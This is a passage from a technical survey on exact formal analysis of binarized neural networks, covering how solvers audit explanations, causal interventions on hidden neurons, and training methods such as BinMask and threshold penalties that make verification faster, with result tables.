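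*Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) applies this idea to several kinds of model, including BNNs, with rules extracted from data. Rules suit tabular data well. In the housing network of Bertossi and León, for instance, fixing the one location bit that is 1 would also determine the other four. However, a future input may break a rule learned from examples, and the guarantee does not cover such an input. Images lack such simple rules, so this approach helps little with most of the networks above.

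### Auditing heuristic explainers

Most explanation software does not guarantee that its explanations hold for the model. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour near the input. Anchor looks for a set of feature values that very probably preserves the label. A solver can test such an explanation by fixing the values of its features and searching for an input that the network labels differently.

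*On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019) did this for boosted trees on five tabular data sets. It calls an explanation optimistic if the solver finds a counterexample:

| Data set | LIME: optimistic | Anchor: optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| adult | 61.3% | 80.5% |
| lending | 24.0% | 3.0% |
| recidivism | 94.1% | 99.4% |
| compas | 71.9% | 84.4% |
| german | 85.3% | 99.7% |

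Heuristic explanations did better in the later study with input constraints, because the constraints ruled out some of the counterexamples. Under these constraints, SHAP's explanations were correct most often, followed by Anchor's and LIME's. Most correct explanations contained features that the solver could remove.

Anchor aims only for a high probability that the label stays the same, so counting the inputs that keep the label is a fairer test than looking for a single counterexample. Zhang and colleagues cite work that uses approximate model counters in this way to assess heuristic explanations of BNNs. Suppose a tool explains the decision for 110 by x1 = 1. A solver rejects this explanation because 101 gets a different label, but a count shows that three of the four inputs with x1 = 1 keep the label. Such a count weighs all inputs equally, whereas Anchor estimates its probability under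 its own distribution, so even a large gap between the two figures does not prove that Anchor miscalculated.

Kar and colleagues compared their explanations with SHAP. They treated a pixel as relevant according to SHAP if its score, positive or negative, exceeded a fixed threshold, and then checked whether the pixel had any connection to the hidden layer. An abductive explanation can never contain an unconnected pixel. On average, 47% of the pixels that SHAP marked as relevant were unconnected:

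| Samples | Time | "Relevant" pixels with no connection |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.7 seconds | 57% |
| 100,000 | 38 seconds | 46% |
| 1,000,000 | 174 seconds | 37% |

This result reflects sampling error rather than a flaw in the Shapley value. If the pixels vary independently, fixing an unconnected pixel never changes the average output, so its exact score is zero and would not exceed any positive threshold. The share also falls as the number of samples grows, as expected with sampling error. The 47% figure is the mean of the three rows and would have been different with another threshold. The warning still matters for users of sampled scores, although if they know the network's weights, they could avoid this particular error by setting the scores of unconnected pixels to zero.

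SHAP scores and abductive explanations can disagree even when both are computed exactly. For the input 111, the only abductive explanation is x2 = 1, so x1 and x3 are irrelevant in that sense. Yet x1 and x3 each have a SHAP score of −1/24, while x2 scores 8/24. The scores for x1 and x3 are negative because SHAP also averages over cases where x2 is not fixed, and in those cases x1 = 1 and x3 = 1 together make an output of 1 less likely.

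## What the encodings preserve of the network's inner workings

The explanations in the previous section relate a network's inputs to its output and leave out the hidden neurons. An encoding preserves a network's function if it gives the same output as the network for every input. It preserves the causal structure if its output also matches the network's when someone makes the same change to a hidden neuron in both. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes having a particular causal structure more generally, as satisfying a set of counterfactual statements about the effects of interventions. All the exact encodings described so far preserve the function on the inputs they cover, but only some preserve the causal structure.

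### Forcing a neuron on or off

An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a constant and leaves the other equations unchanged. *Efficiently Checking Actual Causality with SAT Solving* (Ibrahim, Rehwald and Pretschner, 2019) uses this definition for Boolean models in general, and *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) applies it to neural networks. The definition is easy to apply to a BNN's formula because every neuron has its own variable and constraint. To force h1 off in the running example, we delete "h1 ⇔ at least 2 of x1, x2, not-x3" and add the clause not-h1. The constraints for h2 and y stay the same.

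Without the deletion, adding not-h1 would make the solver search for inputs on which h1 is already off, rather than test the effect of forcing it off. In the original network, no input has x2 = 1, h1 = 0 and y = 0, because the only input with x2 = 1 that leaves h1 off is 011, which turns h2 on. When h1 is forced off, the input 110 produces that combination.

In a clause encoding, we can remove just the last equivalence of the neuron's counter, h1 ⇔ r(3, 2). The rest of the counter stays in the formula but no longer affects h1. Deleting the whole counter would be wrong if several neurons share parts of it, as in the method of Cheng and colleagues. We have to make the change before the solver simplifies the formula, since simplification can eliminate hidden variables. We can force only a neuron's output, not its weighted sum or its normalized value, because the encoding has already folded these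 into the threshold.

The table shows the effect of several interventions on two inputs:

| Input | h1, h2 normally | Forced off | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 1, 0 | nothing | 1 |
| 110 | 1, 0 | h1 | 0 |
| 010 | 1, 1 | nothing | 1 |
| 010 | 1, 1 | h1 | 1 |
| 010 | 1, 1 | h2 | 1 |
| 010 | 1, 1 | h1 and h2 | 0 |

On input 110, only h1 is active, so forcing it off changes the decision. On input 010, both hidden neurons are active and either is enough to keep y true. An experimenter who switched off one neuron at a time would wrongly conclude that the hidden layer doesn't matter on 010.

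A solver can also check the effect of an intervention across a whole region of inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) does this for ordinary floating-point networks. It looks for circuits, which are parts of a network that reproduce its output while the neurons outside them are held at fixed values. The query joins the full network to a copy in which only the circuit is active, and a verifier checks that the two outputs stay close throughout the region. On an MNIST network, only 19% of the circuits found by testing sampled inputs passed this check. Circuits built with the verifier all passed and were not much larger, averaging 15.8 neurons instead of 12.6, but each took about ten minutes to find instead of a third of a second.

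For a BNN, the same kind of query can require identical labels. On the four inputs that differ from 110 in at most one bit, h1 is always on, so h1 and the output neuron form a circuit that gives the right answer whatever the value of h2. This fails on the full input space, where fixing h2 at 0 makes the output wrong on 001 and 011.

### What a decision diagram leaves out

A reduced OBDD over the inputs has no variable for h1 or h2, so there is nothing to force. Since the diagram depends only on the function and the variable order, networks with different hidden neurons can share it. The simplest way to produce such a pair is to negate h1 and its outgoing weight:

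- g1 = sign(−x1 − x2 + x3)
- h2 = sign(−x1 + x2 + x3)
- y = sign(−g1 + h2)

The sum inside g1 has three terms and is never zero, so g1 is always the opposite of h1. The new minus sign in y cancels this change, so the diagram stays the same. But on input 110, g1 is already off, so forcing the first hidden neuron off changes nothing in this network, whereas it changes the decision in the original.

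One could reply that this is mere renaming, since forcing g1 on has the same effect as forcing h1 off. The reply does not work for a third network:

- a = sign(x1 + x2 + x3 + 2), which means "at least 1 of x1, x2, x3"
- b = sign(−x1 + x2 − x3 + 2), which means "at least 1 of not-x1, x2, not-x3"
- y = sign(a + b − 1), which means "both a and b"

Neurons a and b compute the two clauses of the function's CNF formula, so this network also has the same diagram. On input 010, both neurons are on, and forcing either one off changes the decision. In the original network, changing any single hidden neuron does not change the decision on that input, so the two networks differ in more than how their neurons are named.

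Compilers represent the hidden neurons in their intermediate steps. Until Shi and colleagues combine the neurons' circuits into one SDD, every hidden neuron has an output wire that we could cut.

Zhang and colleagues could save their intermediate diagrams, which still contain hidden variables, but this would not fully solve the problem, because each diagram covers only the feasible outputs of the previous block. For inputs near 110, those outputs are (1, 0) and (1, 1). Forcing h1 off produces (0, 0) or (0, 1), and the output block's diagrams have no label for either.

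If an engineer knows in advance which neuron to study, a better option is to delete that neuron's constraint and compile the neuron as an extra input. For h1, the resulting function is "h1, or at least 2 of not-x1, x2, x3". The engineer can use its five-node diagram to answer any question about forcing h1. But each additional neuron treated this way adds a variable to the compilation, which is already the bottleneck.

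### A causal model of a spiking network

Kar and colleagues make the causal reading explicit for binary spiking networks, whose neurons carry charge over from one time step to the next. Their binary causal model has one Boolean variable for each neuron at each time step, which is true if the neuron fires at that step. The variables of the input neurons are exogenous, meaning that their values come from outside the model. All the others are endogenous, and each has a structural equation of the form "this variable is true exactly when…". Every non-input neuron is silent at step 0. With weights of 0 and 1, a neuron fires at a later step t in either of two cases:

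- It did not fire at step t − 1, and its stored charge plus the number of connected neurons firing now reaches its threshold.
- It fired at step t − 1, which reset its charge to zero, and the number of connected neurons firing now reaches the threshold without any stored charge.

The correspondence theorem states that a record of which neurons fire at which steps satisfies all the equations if and only if it is a possible run of the network.

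This match is stronger than equal outputs because it includes the hidden neurons, but it covers only runs in which no neuron is forced to a value. That isn't enough to preserve the causal structure. If we replace the equation for y in the running example with "y ⇔ x2 or (x1 XOR x3)", the same eight assignments satisfy the equations, but forcing h1 off no longer affects y on any input. To preserve the causal structure, each neuron's equation must also depend on the same neurons as in the network. The equations of Kar and colleagues meet this condition, although it isn't part of the theorem.

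Kar and colleagues define no interventions, and stored charge makes interventions harder to interpret. Take a neuron with threshold 2 that receives two spikes at step 1 and none at step 2. It normally fires at step 1, loses its charge and stays silent at step 2. If we force it to be silent at step 1, the rule for the charge leaves the two units in place, so the intervention only delays the spike to step 2. An experimenter might prefer to remove the charge too, but the charge has no variable of its own. The problem doesn't arise with a single time step.

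### What the unconnected-input result shows

Kar and colleagues also prove that an abductive explanation never contains an input with no connection to the hidden layer. Such an input appears in no equation, so removing it from an explanation would leave the guarantee intact. An explanation that contained it would therefore not be minimal.

The result is correct, but it depends little on the causal model. Their definition of an explanation uses the equations only as premises from which the output must follow, so any formula with the same outputs would give the same explanations, including one read off an OBDD. Minimality alone also proves the stronger result that, for every value in an abductive explanation, flipping that one bit changes the decision on some input. Explanations therefore also exclude inputs that have connections but never affect the decision, like the pixels near the middle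 of the image that Shi and colleagues found.

Neither result shows which hidden neurons an input variable acts through, or that the variable caused the decision. For example, {x2 = 1} is an abductive explanation for the input 110, but the output would still be 1 if x2 were 0.

### Actual causes

Kar and colleagues leave actual causation, the question of what caused one particular outcome, to future work. The definition that Ibrahim and colleagues use comes from Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, in its 2015 version. A set of variable values is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

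1. The values and the outcome both occurred.
2. Changing the values would have prevented the outcome, possibly while we hold some other variables at the values they actually had.
3. No smaller set meets the first two conditions.

The clause about holding other variables fixed is where the hidden neurons come in. In the running example, three pairs of input values are actual causes of y = 1 on 110:

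| Values changed | Held fixed | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 and x2 | nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x2 and x3 | nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x1 and x3 | h2 = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two pairs are the contrastive explanations from the previous section. The third is not one, because flipping x1 and x3 gives 011, which turns h1 off but turns h2 on, so the output is still 1. Holding h2 at its actual value shows the role that x1 and x3 played through h1.

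In the network with neurons a and b, the same pair is not a cause, because x2 = 1 is enough to keep both neurons on. Two networks with the same OBDD can therefore differ in the actual causes of the same decision, so no program can identify those causes from the diagram alone.

The two active neurons on 010 match a standard example in this literature, in which lightning and an arsonist each start a fire that would have burned down the forest on its own. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) notes that each is a cause under the two earlier versions of the definition. Under the 2015 version, only the pair is a cause, and *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) assigns each member a responsibility of 1/2. The choice of definition changes only what is called a cause, not the effects of the interventions.

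A SAT solver can check a proposed cause. Ibrahim and colleagues negate the cause's values, require the outcome to fail, and let every other variable either obey its equation or keep its actual value. Their checks took less than five seconds on models with more than 4,000 variables. A BNN with 784 pixels and 200 hidden neurons has fewer variables, but each neuron counts hundreds of literals, so the check could still take much longer. The model of Kar and colleagues would also need a small change, an endogenous copy of each pixel, because its pixels are exogenous and the definition allows only endogenous variables in a cause.

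### Whether neuron equations amount to understanding

In the formula for a digit classifier, a hidden neuron might be on exactly when at least 392 of 784 literals are true. This condition is complete and correct, but it does not show a reader what the neuron detects. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats an interpretation as a causal model that abstracts the network, and notes that every circuit is trivially an interpretation of itself, though not a very useful one. A formula with one variable per neuron comes close to that trivial case.

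Binary weights also do not seem to make a network learn a more readable method. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) tested this on modular arithmetic, which has simple discrete solutions. The networks instead learned methods based on Fourier transforms, much like those of full-precision networks. Not every layer was binarized, so the finding may not extend to strict BNNs.

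*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes a pragmatic view on which an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and manipulate the system. By this standard, neuron equations are a good enough explanation, since they give the exact result of every intervention on the neurons' outputs.

Binarization also removes an ambiguity that affects ordinary networks. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR. They found 85 circuits that each reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and an average of 536 ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates. Many of these readings exist because the activations are real numbers, and an interpreter can choose which ones count as 0 and which as 1. In a BNN, the activations are already bits and the weights determine each gate. But there can still be more than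 one circuit to choose from, as on input 010, where either h1 or h2 is enough.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) gives another reason to value binary activations. A full explanation of a node has to cover how strongly it is active as well as when, unless the strength is irrelevant. The paper therefore tests how well a model works after step functions replace its node values. A BNN's neurons are already binary, so they have no varying strength to explain. But some nodes in the paper seem understandable without being binary, such as one with three values for "outside a list", "inside a list" and "inside a nested list". A BNN would need at least two neurons to represent those values, and each might mean little by itself.

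The equations are perhaps most useful for testing a proposed interpretation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) defines a constructive abstraction, in which each variable of a simpler algorithm corresponds to its own group of neurons. Suppose the running example first computes D = x1 XOR x3 and then "x2 or D". The hidden layer contains D, since h1 and h2 differ exactly when x1 and x3 do.

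To test the proposal, we copy D from a run on one input into a run on another. On 000, D is 0 and both hidden neurons are off. If we copy D = 0 into the run on 110, the proposed algorithm outputs 1, because x2 is 1. But if we copy the two hidden values from 000 into the network's run on 110, y becomes 0. The proposal fails because the hidden pair also carries the value of x2, and the output neuron has no other access to it. The readable formula from the first section, x2 OR (x1 XOR x3), therefore gives the network's correct output but misdescribes how the network computes it.

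Passing such a test would not be conclusive either. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records the gender of a sentence's subject but has no outgoing connections, so the model's behaviour stays the same. A method that searches for features in combinations of neurons can still link this neuron to the direction that controls whether a verb is singular or plural. Swapping the combined feature then makes gender appear to control the verb. Sutter and colleagues also found such spurious features in real models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

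In a BNN's formula, the added neuron would be easy to spot, because its variable would appear in no other neuron's constraint and forcing it would change nothing. But this check applies to individual neurons. The same illusion could still arise when interpreting groups of neurons, which the pair h1 and h2 suggests we may have to do.

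## Training networks that are easier to analyse

Two BNNs with the same architecture and nearly the same accuracy can differ in solving time by a factor of thousands. The difference depends on how many weights are zero, which layers the zeros are in, and how high the neurons' thresholds are. Training can influence all three, and most methods for this come from two papers published in 2020. One is by Jia and Rinard. The other, *In Search for a SAT-Friendly Binarized Neural Network Architecture*, by Narodytska, Zhang and colleagues, examines the formula from a solver developer's point of view and changes the training accordingly.

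### What slows a solver down

A plain BNN has no zero weights, so each neuron in a fully connected layer takes every output of the previous layer as an input. The sequential counter uses n × k auxiliary variables for a neuron with n inputs and threshold k. Removing 90% of the inputs can remove 99% of these variables, because k shrinks along with n.

High thresholds also delay inferences in solvers that keep each neuron as a single constraint. Two true literals can settle the output of "at least 2 of 100 literals", but a solver must assign values to at least 50 literals before it can settle the output of "at least 50 of 100".

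Narodytska and colleagues point to a further obstacle: each neuron's constraint makes its output true exactly when a condition on its inputs holds. In the running example, x1 = 0 fixes x2 and x3 if h1 is known to be true, but implies nothing about them while h1 has no assigned value. Nearly every constraint in the formula has this form, so a solver may have to guess many values before it reaches a contradiction.

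They also considered letting the neurons of a layer share partial counts, as Cheng and colleagues do, but ordinary training produces no regular pattern of weights to exploit. They suggest weight matrices with a fixed pattern of zeros as future work.

### Sparse weights and stable neurons

To get zero weights, Narodytska and colleagues used ternary quantization, which turns a weight's real-valued copy w into sign(w) if |w| is at least T and into 0 otherwise. They set T to 0.03 or 0.04, depending on the data set. In some networks they also penalized the absolute values of the weights (an L1 penalty), which pushes more of those values below T.

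They dealt with the "exactly when" problem by making neurons stable. A neuron is stable if its output is the same for every input the query allows, so the encoder can replace its constraint with a constant. Suppose a query fixes x1 = +1 and x3 = −1 and leaves x2 free. The sum x1 + x2 − x3 then lies between 1 and 3, so h1 is always true. During training, they computed a lower bound lb and an upper bound ub on each neuron's sum and added the term −tanh(1 + lb·ub) to the loss. If the bounds are large in magnitude, the term is close to −1 when they have the same sign and close to +1 when they have opposite signs. This stabilized about 40% of the neurons on average.

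The test networks had 784 inputs, hidden layers of 500, 300, 200 and 100 neurons, and 10 outputs. The table gives test accuracy and the number of non-zero weights:

| Training | MNIST | Clothing | MNIST-back-image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 96.5%, 623,000 | 82.1%, 623,000 | 74.3%, 623,000 |
| Ternary | 96.4%, 32,000 | 84.1%, 37,000 | 78.2%, 41,000 |
| Ternary, stable | 95.9%, 32,000 | 83.2%, 37,000 | 78.3%, 38,000 |
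| Ternary, L1 | 96.0%, 20,000 | 83.7%, 35,000 | 78.4%, 36,000 |
| Ternary, L1, stable | 95.2%, 20,000 | 82.9%, 37,000 | 80.0%, 34,000 |

About 95% of the weights were unnecessary. On the two harder data sets, the sparse networks were more accurate than the plain ones, perhaps because a smaller network overfits less.

The plain networks were too large to analyse, and most attempts ran out of memory at 10 gigabytes. For the sparse networks, the solver settled at least 95 of 100 robustness queries within 100 seconds each in all but one setting, with changes of up to 20 grey levels. Stabilization made solving another 3 to 6 times faster. But the stabilized network was less robust on MNIST, where 43 of 100 images had a counterexample within five grey levels, compared with 13 for the same kind of network without stabilization.

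Narodytska and colleagues report an overall gain of 10 to 20 times over earlier work, for both verification and approximate counting. Their counter finished about 80% of its queries within ten minutes, while Baluta and colleagues had allowed 24 hours. Some of the speed-up may come from easier queries, because Baluta and colleagues let any pixel flip, whereas a limit of five grey levels allows only pixels already within five levels of the black-white boundary to flip.

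### Spreading the zeros across layers

Jia and Rinard found that ternary quantization works less well for convolutional networks, because it puts most of the zeros outside the convolutional layers. A convolutional layer applies the same few weights at every position of the image, so each non-zero weight appears in the constraints of many neurons and adds far more work for the solver than a weight in a fully connected layer.

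Their small MNIST network shows how much this matters. It has two convolutional layers, a fully connected layer and an output layer. The connection counts below follow from the architecture and the share of zeros in each layer, ignoring the padded border:

| Layer | Weights | Connections | Left by ternary | Left by BinMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 256 | 50,176 | 42,000 | 4,500 |
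| Second convolution | 8,192 | 401,408 | 241,000 | 40,000 |
| Fully connected | 156,800 | 156,800 | 25,000 | 27,000 |
| Output | 1,000 | 1,000 | 640 | 80 |

The two methods set a similar share of all weights to zero, 81% and 84%, because the fully connected layer holds 94% of the weights, but ternary quantization leaves more than four times as many connections.

BinMask, their alternative, gives every weight W a separate real-valued mask M, and the network uses

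sign(W) · (sign(M) + 1)/2.

The second factor is 1 if M is at least zero and 0 otherwise. All masks start positive, so training begins with a dense network. Weight decay then pulls the positive masks towards zero, and a weight becomes zero when its mask turns negative. BinMask determines a weight's sign separately from whether it is zero, while ternary quantization uses one number for both, and BinMask needs no threshold T.

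On 40 MNIST images, the mean solving time fell from 756 seconds with ternary quantization to 0.002 seconds with BinMask. Six of the ternary runs reached the one-hour limit, which inflates the first mean, but the median also fell by a factor of about 2,000, from 4.3 to 0.002 seconds. On CIFAR10, the mean fell from 0.267 to 0.003 seconds. Test accuracy hardly changed, from 97.59% to 97.35% on MNIST and from 54.78% to 55.22% on CIFAR10.

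### Lowering the thresholds

BinMask alone did not help with the larger MNIST network, which has four convolutional and three fully connected layers and whose average threshold was still 119. Jia and Rinard therefore added a penalty called cardinality bound decay to the training loss. For a neuron with threshold b, the penalty is

η · max(b − 5, 0),

where η sets its strength. Thresholds of 5 or less cost nothing.

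A neuron with a low threshold needs fewer auxiliary variables, allows earlier inferences and has a more predictable output. For example, if a neuron has 26 inputs whose literals behave like independent fair coin flips, a threshold of 13 is met 58% of the time, which makes the output hard to predict, while a threshold of 5 is met 99.97% of the time. A neuron whose output almost never changes also passes very little information to the next layer, which probably explains part of the loss in accuracy.

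The next table shows the effect on the larger network after training against attacks, with brightness changes of up to 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR10. Verifiable accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the solver proves that no allowed change alters the label. Jia and Rinard did not compute it for the slowest networks.

| Data set | η | Mean threshold | Mean solving time | Test accuracy | Verifiable accuracy |
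|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 | 148.3 | 2,443 s | 98.88% | – |
| MNIST | 0.00001 | 4.3 | 32.8 s | 97.37% | – |
| MNIST | 0.0001 | 3.2 | 0.009 s | 96.97% | 69.04% |
| MNIST | 0.0005 | 2.7 | 0.005 s | 96.26% | 72.48% |
| CIFAR10 | 0 | 123.8 | 206 s | 53.91% | – |
| CIFAR10 | 0.00001 | 3.1 | 0.010 s | 40.80% | 19.28% |
| CIFAR10 | 0.0001 | 2.7 | 0.009 s | 38.75% | 18.81% |
| CIFAR10 | 0.0005 | 2.1 | 0.009 s | 35.17% | 20.08% |

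On MNIST, the strongest penalty cut the mean time by a factor of nearly 500,000 and lowered test accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. On CIFAR10, it lowered accuracy by 18.7 points, more than a third of the network's total. The mean also exaggerates the speed-up on CIFAR10, because without the penalty the median image took only 0.052 seconds, and two of the 40 images account for most of the mean of 206 seconds. The weakest penalty would have removed these delays and kept accuracy 5.6 points higher than the strongest penalty, which Jia and Rinard used by default.

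The penalty works much better in combination with BinMask than with ternary quantization. These are results for the larger MNIST network with ordinary training:

| Training | Mean threshold | Highest threshold | Mean solving time | Timeouts | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ternary | 115.3 | – | 2,522 s | 68% | 99.07% |
| BinMask | 119.4 | – | 2,595 s | 70% | 98.94% |
| Ternary, penalty | 4.3 | 146.3 | 886 s | 20% | 95.58% |
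| Ternary, tenfold penalty | 3.2 | 157.7 | 342 s | 5% | 92.91% |
| BinMask, penalty | 3.8 | 22.3 | 0.664 s | 0% | 96.88% |

With ternary quantization, the mean threshold fell, but some thresholds stayed above 140, and even making the penalty ten times larger did not lower them. A few neurons with such high thresholds may be enough to keep solving slow. BinMask and the penalty also help other solvers, so the gains do not depend on MiniSatCS.

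### Better gradients for adversarial training

A fast solver is of little use if it mostly finds counterexamples, so the network must also be robust. The usual way to make it robust is adversarial training, which attacks the network at every training step and trains it on the altered images. Jia and Rinard attacked with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves the pixels in the direction that raises the network's error while keeping each one within ε of its original value.

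PGD follows a gradient, but the standard straight-through estimator sets that gradient to zero at every neuron where the sign function's input lies outside the range from −1 to +1, which weakens the attack. A network trained against these weakened attacks may therefore learn to resist them and score well against PGD, while an exact verifier still finds many counterexamples.

Adaptive gradient cancelling replaces the hard cut-off with a smooth factor. If g is the gradient arriving from the next layer, the neuron passes back

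(1 − tanh²(αr)) · g.

For r = 1.5, the standard rule passes back none of the gradient. The new rule passes back 49% if α = 0.6, 18% if α = 1, and almost nothing if α = 3. At the start of each training epoch, the program tries several values of α between 0.6 and 3 and keeps the one with which PGD most often makes the network misclassify inputs. For the larger networks, Jia and Rinard also used the verifier in the last ten epochs to find adversarial examples where PGD had failed.

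The larger CIFAR10 network, with changes of up to 8/255, gave these results:

| Backward rule | Test accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Verifiable accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard cut-off | 35.42% | 22.79% | 11.13% |
| Smooth, α = 1 | 38.79% | 24.98% | 14.70% |
| Smooth, adaptive α | 35.17% | 24.69% | 20.08% |
| Adaptive α, verifier's examples | 35.00% | 26.41% | 22.55% |

Verifiable accuracy doubled while test accuracy stayed almost the same, but accuracy under PGD rose by less than four points. Someone who measured robustness only with PGD would have missed most of the improvement.

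Jia and Rinard show that networks trained against stronger attacks are faster to verify, though they give no solving times for the different backward rules. Verifying the small MNIST network against input changes of up to 0.3 took 0.071 seconds per image after training with changes of up to 0.1, and 0.0006 seconds after training with changes of up to 0.3. They suggest that the neurons of a robust network react less to the input, so the solver can learn simpler clauses.

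### Results beside real-valued networks

Jia and Rinard compared their BNNs with real-valued networks of the same architectures. They took the figures for the real-valued networks from published results by Xiao and colleagues, who used an exact verifier based on integer programming and had also trained their networks to be easy to verify. Both groups limited solving to 120 seconds per image. Times are averages per image, and the total includes building the formula or integer program.

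| Data set, ε | Network | Test accuracy | Verifiable accuracy | Solving time | Total time | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Small BNN | 97.44% | 89.29% | 0.0004 s | 0.016 s | 0 |
| | Small real-valued | 98.68% | 94.33% | 0.49 s | 5.47 s | 0.05% |
| | Large BNN | 97.46% | 91.68% | 0.0025 s | 0.112 s | 0 |
| | Large real-valued | 98.95% | 95.6% | 0.27 s | 157 s | 0 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Small BNN | 94.31% | 66.42% | 0.0006 s | 0.015 s | 0 |
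| | Small real-valued | 97.33% | 80.68% | 2.78 s | 7.12 s | 1.02% |
| | Large BNN | 96.36% | 77.59% | 0.0039 s | 0.118 s | 0 |
| | Large real-valued | 97.54% | 59.6% | 37.5 s | 204 s | 24.1% |
| CIFAR10, 2/255 | Small BNN | 46.58% | 26.13% | 0.0013 s | 0.027 s | 0 |
| | Small real-valued | 61.12% | 45.93% | 13.5 s | 66.1 s | 1.86% |
| | Large BNN | 47.35% | 30.49% | 0.0097 s | 0.175 s | 0 |
| | Large real-valued | 61.41% | 41.4% | 29.9 s | 366 s | 9.6% |
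| CIFAR10, 8/255 | Small BNN | 37.75% | 18.93% | 0.0014 s | 0.033 s | 0 |
| | Small real-valued | 40.45% | 20.27% | 22.3 s | 60.7 s | 2.47% |
| | Large BNN | 35.00% | 22.55% | 0.0090 s | 0.178 s | 0 |
| | Large real-valued | 42.81% | 19.8% | 20.1 s | 422 s | 5.4% |

In total time, verifying the BNNs was between 338 and 2,441 times faster than verifying the real-valued networks. Much of the gap comes from preparing the query. For a real-valued network, the program has to compute new bounds on the hidden neurons for each image, which took nearly all of the 157 seconds for the large MNIST network at ε = 0.1. A BNN's formula needs only one pass over the weights. In solving time alone, the BNNs were between 109 and 15,897 times faster. The real-valued times come from another group's experiments, and Xiao and colleagues tested their large networks on only 1,000 images. These limitations could explain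 small differences in speed, but not a factor of several hundred.

Jia and Rinard call the verifiable accuracy comparable in most cases, but it was lower on CIFAR10 at ε = 2/255, where the small BNN lost 20 points and the large one lost 11. The BNNs also lost about 14 points of test accuracy there. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the small BNN lost 14 points of verifiable accuracy.

The large BNNs had higher verifiable accuracy than the real-valued networks on MNIST at 0.3 and on CIFAR10 at 8/255. But images on which the solver timed out do not count as verified. If the real-valued networks were robust on all of their timed-out images, they would reach 83.7% and 25.2%, ahead of the BNNs' 77.59% and 22.55%.

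The table slightly understates the verifiable accuracy BNNs can reach at the smaller perturbations, because it pairs each ε with a network trained for that ε. For example, the small CIFAR10 network trained for ε = 8/255 reaches 32.18% verifiable accuracy at 2/255, six points more than the one trained for 2/255, although its test accuracy is nine points lower.

### Progress since 2020

Real-valued networks have improved since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) lists a CIFAR10 network with 83.54% test accuracy and 66.04% verifiable accuracy at ε = 2/255, and another with 57.19% and 35.49% at ε = 8/255. The 66.04% is about twice the best verifiable accuracy that Jia and Rinard reached with a BNN. Verification is still slow. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, the verifier timed out on 6.6% of the images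 at ε = 2/255, and Ladner and colleagues describe verification as a major bottleneck for progress in training robust networks.

Training methods for verifiable BNNs do not seem to have advanced in the same way, because recent work has concentrated on solvers. In 2025, Yang and colleagues cited only the two 2020 papers as attempts to speed up BNN verification through sparsity. Their benchmark queries come from networks trained in 2019, before either method existed. *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (2025) also concerns solving rather than training. Nobody appears to have combined the newer solvers with BinMask and low thresholds on a task harder than CIFAR10.

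### Networks for traffic signs

Traffic sign recognition is a more practical test, since cars have limited computing power and a misread sign can be dangerous. In *Architecturing Binarized Neural Networks for Traffic Sign Recognition*, Postovan and Erașcu (2023) designed BNNs for this task with later verification in mind. They trained the networks on 43 classes of German road signs and tried to keep the number of parameters low.

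Max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each 2 × 2 patch, reduced the parameters of one network from 2 million to 108,000, but its accuracy collapsed from 78% to 5%. Adding batch normalization after the last pooling layer brought accuracy back to 51%, and deeper networks with both kinds of layer exceeded 90%:

| Image size | Neurons in added dense layer | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
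| 64 × 64 | 1,024 | 1,775,264 | 96.45% |
| 48 × 48 | 256 | 905,120 | 95.28% |
| 48 × 48 | none | 225,632 | 94.67% |
| 64 × 64 | none | 159,584 | 93.83% |

The best real-valued network cited reaches 99.46% accuracy, and humans reach 98.84%. The smallest BNN in the table has about one-eleventh as many parameters as the largest and is only 2.6 percentage points less accurate. However, parameter count predicts solving time poorly for convolutional networks, and the networks in the table have no zero weights and no limit on their thresholds. They are also not strict BNNs, because they take unbinarized colour images as input. Binarizing the input reduced accuracy drastically.

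Postovan and Erașcu (2023), in *Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks*, submitted the two larger networks in the table to the 2023 verification competition, along with a purely binary one that has a million parameters and 81.54% accuracy. The benchmark had 45 queries, made up of three images per network and changes of up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 levels of brightness out of 255. Each tool had eight minutes per query. Four of the seven tools produced answers:

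| Tool | Robustness proved | Counterexample found | Wrong or unsupported answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 39 | 3 |
| NeuralSAT | 0 | 31 | 4 |
| Marabou | 0 | 18 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 7 | 1 |

The lack of proofs is due more to the networks than to the tools. Since 39 of the 45 queries have counterexamples, at most six could have been proved. Nine queries allow a change of only one brightness level, so at least three of those nine images have a counterexample even at that distance. Postovan and Erașcu do not mention adversarial training. When trained without it, Jia and Rinard's CIFAR10 networks did no better, with zero verifiable accuracy at 2/255 on a sample of 40 images. The competition still used the three traffic sign networks as a benchmark in 2026.

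## How network size and accuracy limit exact analysis

Exact methods have so far covered small networks that are accurate only on simple tasks. One reason is that the questions these methods try to answer are provably hard in general. Another is that designers make networks more accurate by restoring real-valued parts that are difficult to encode exactly.

### What the hardness results rule out

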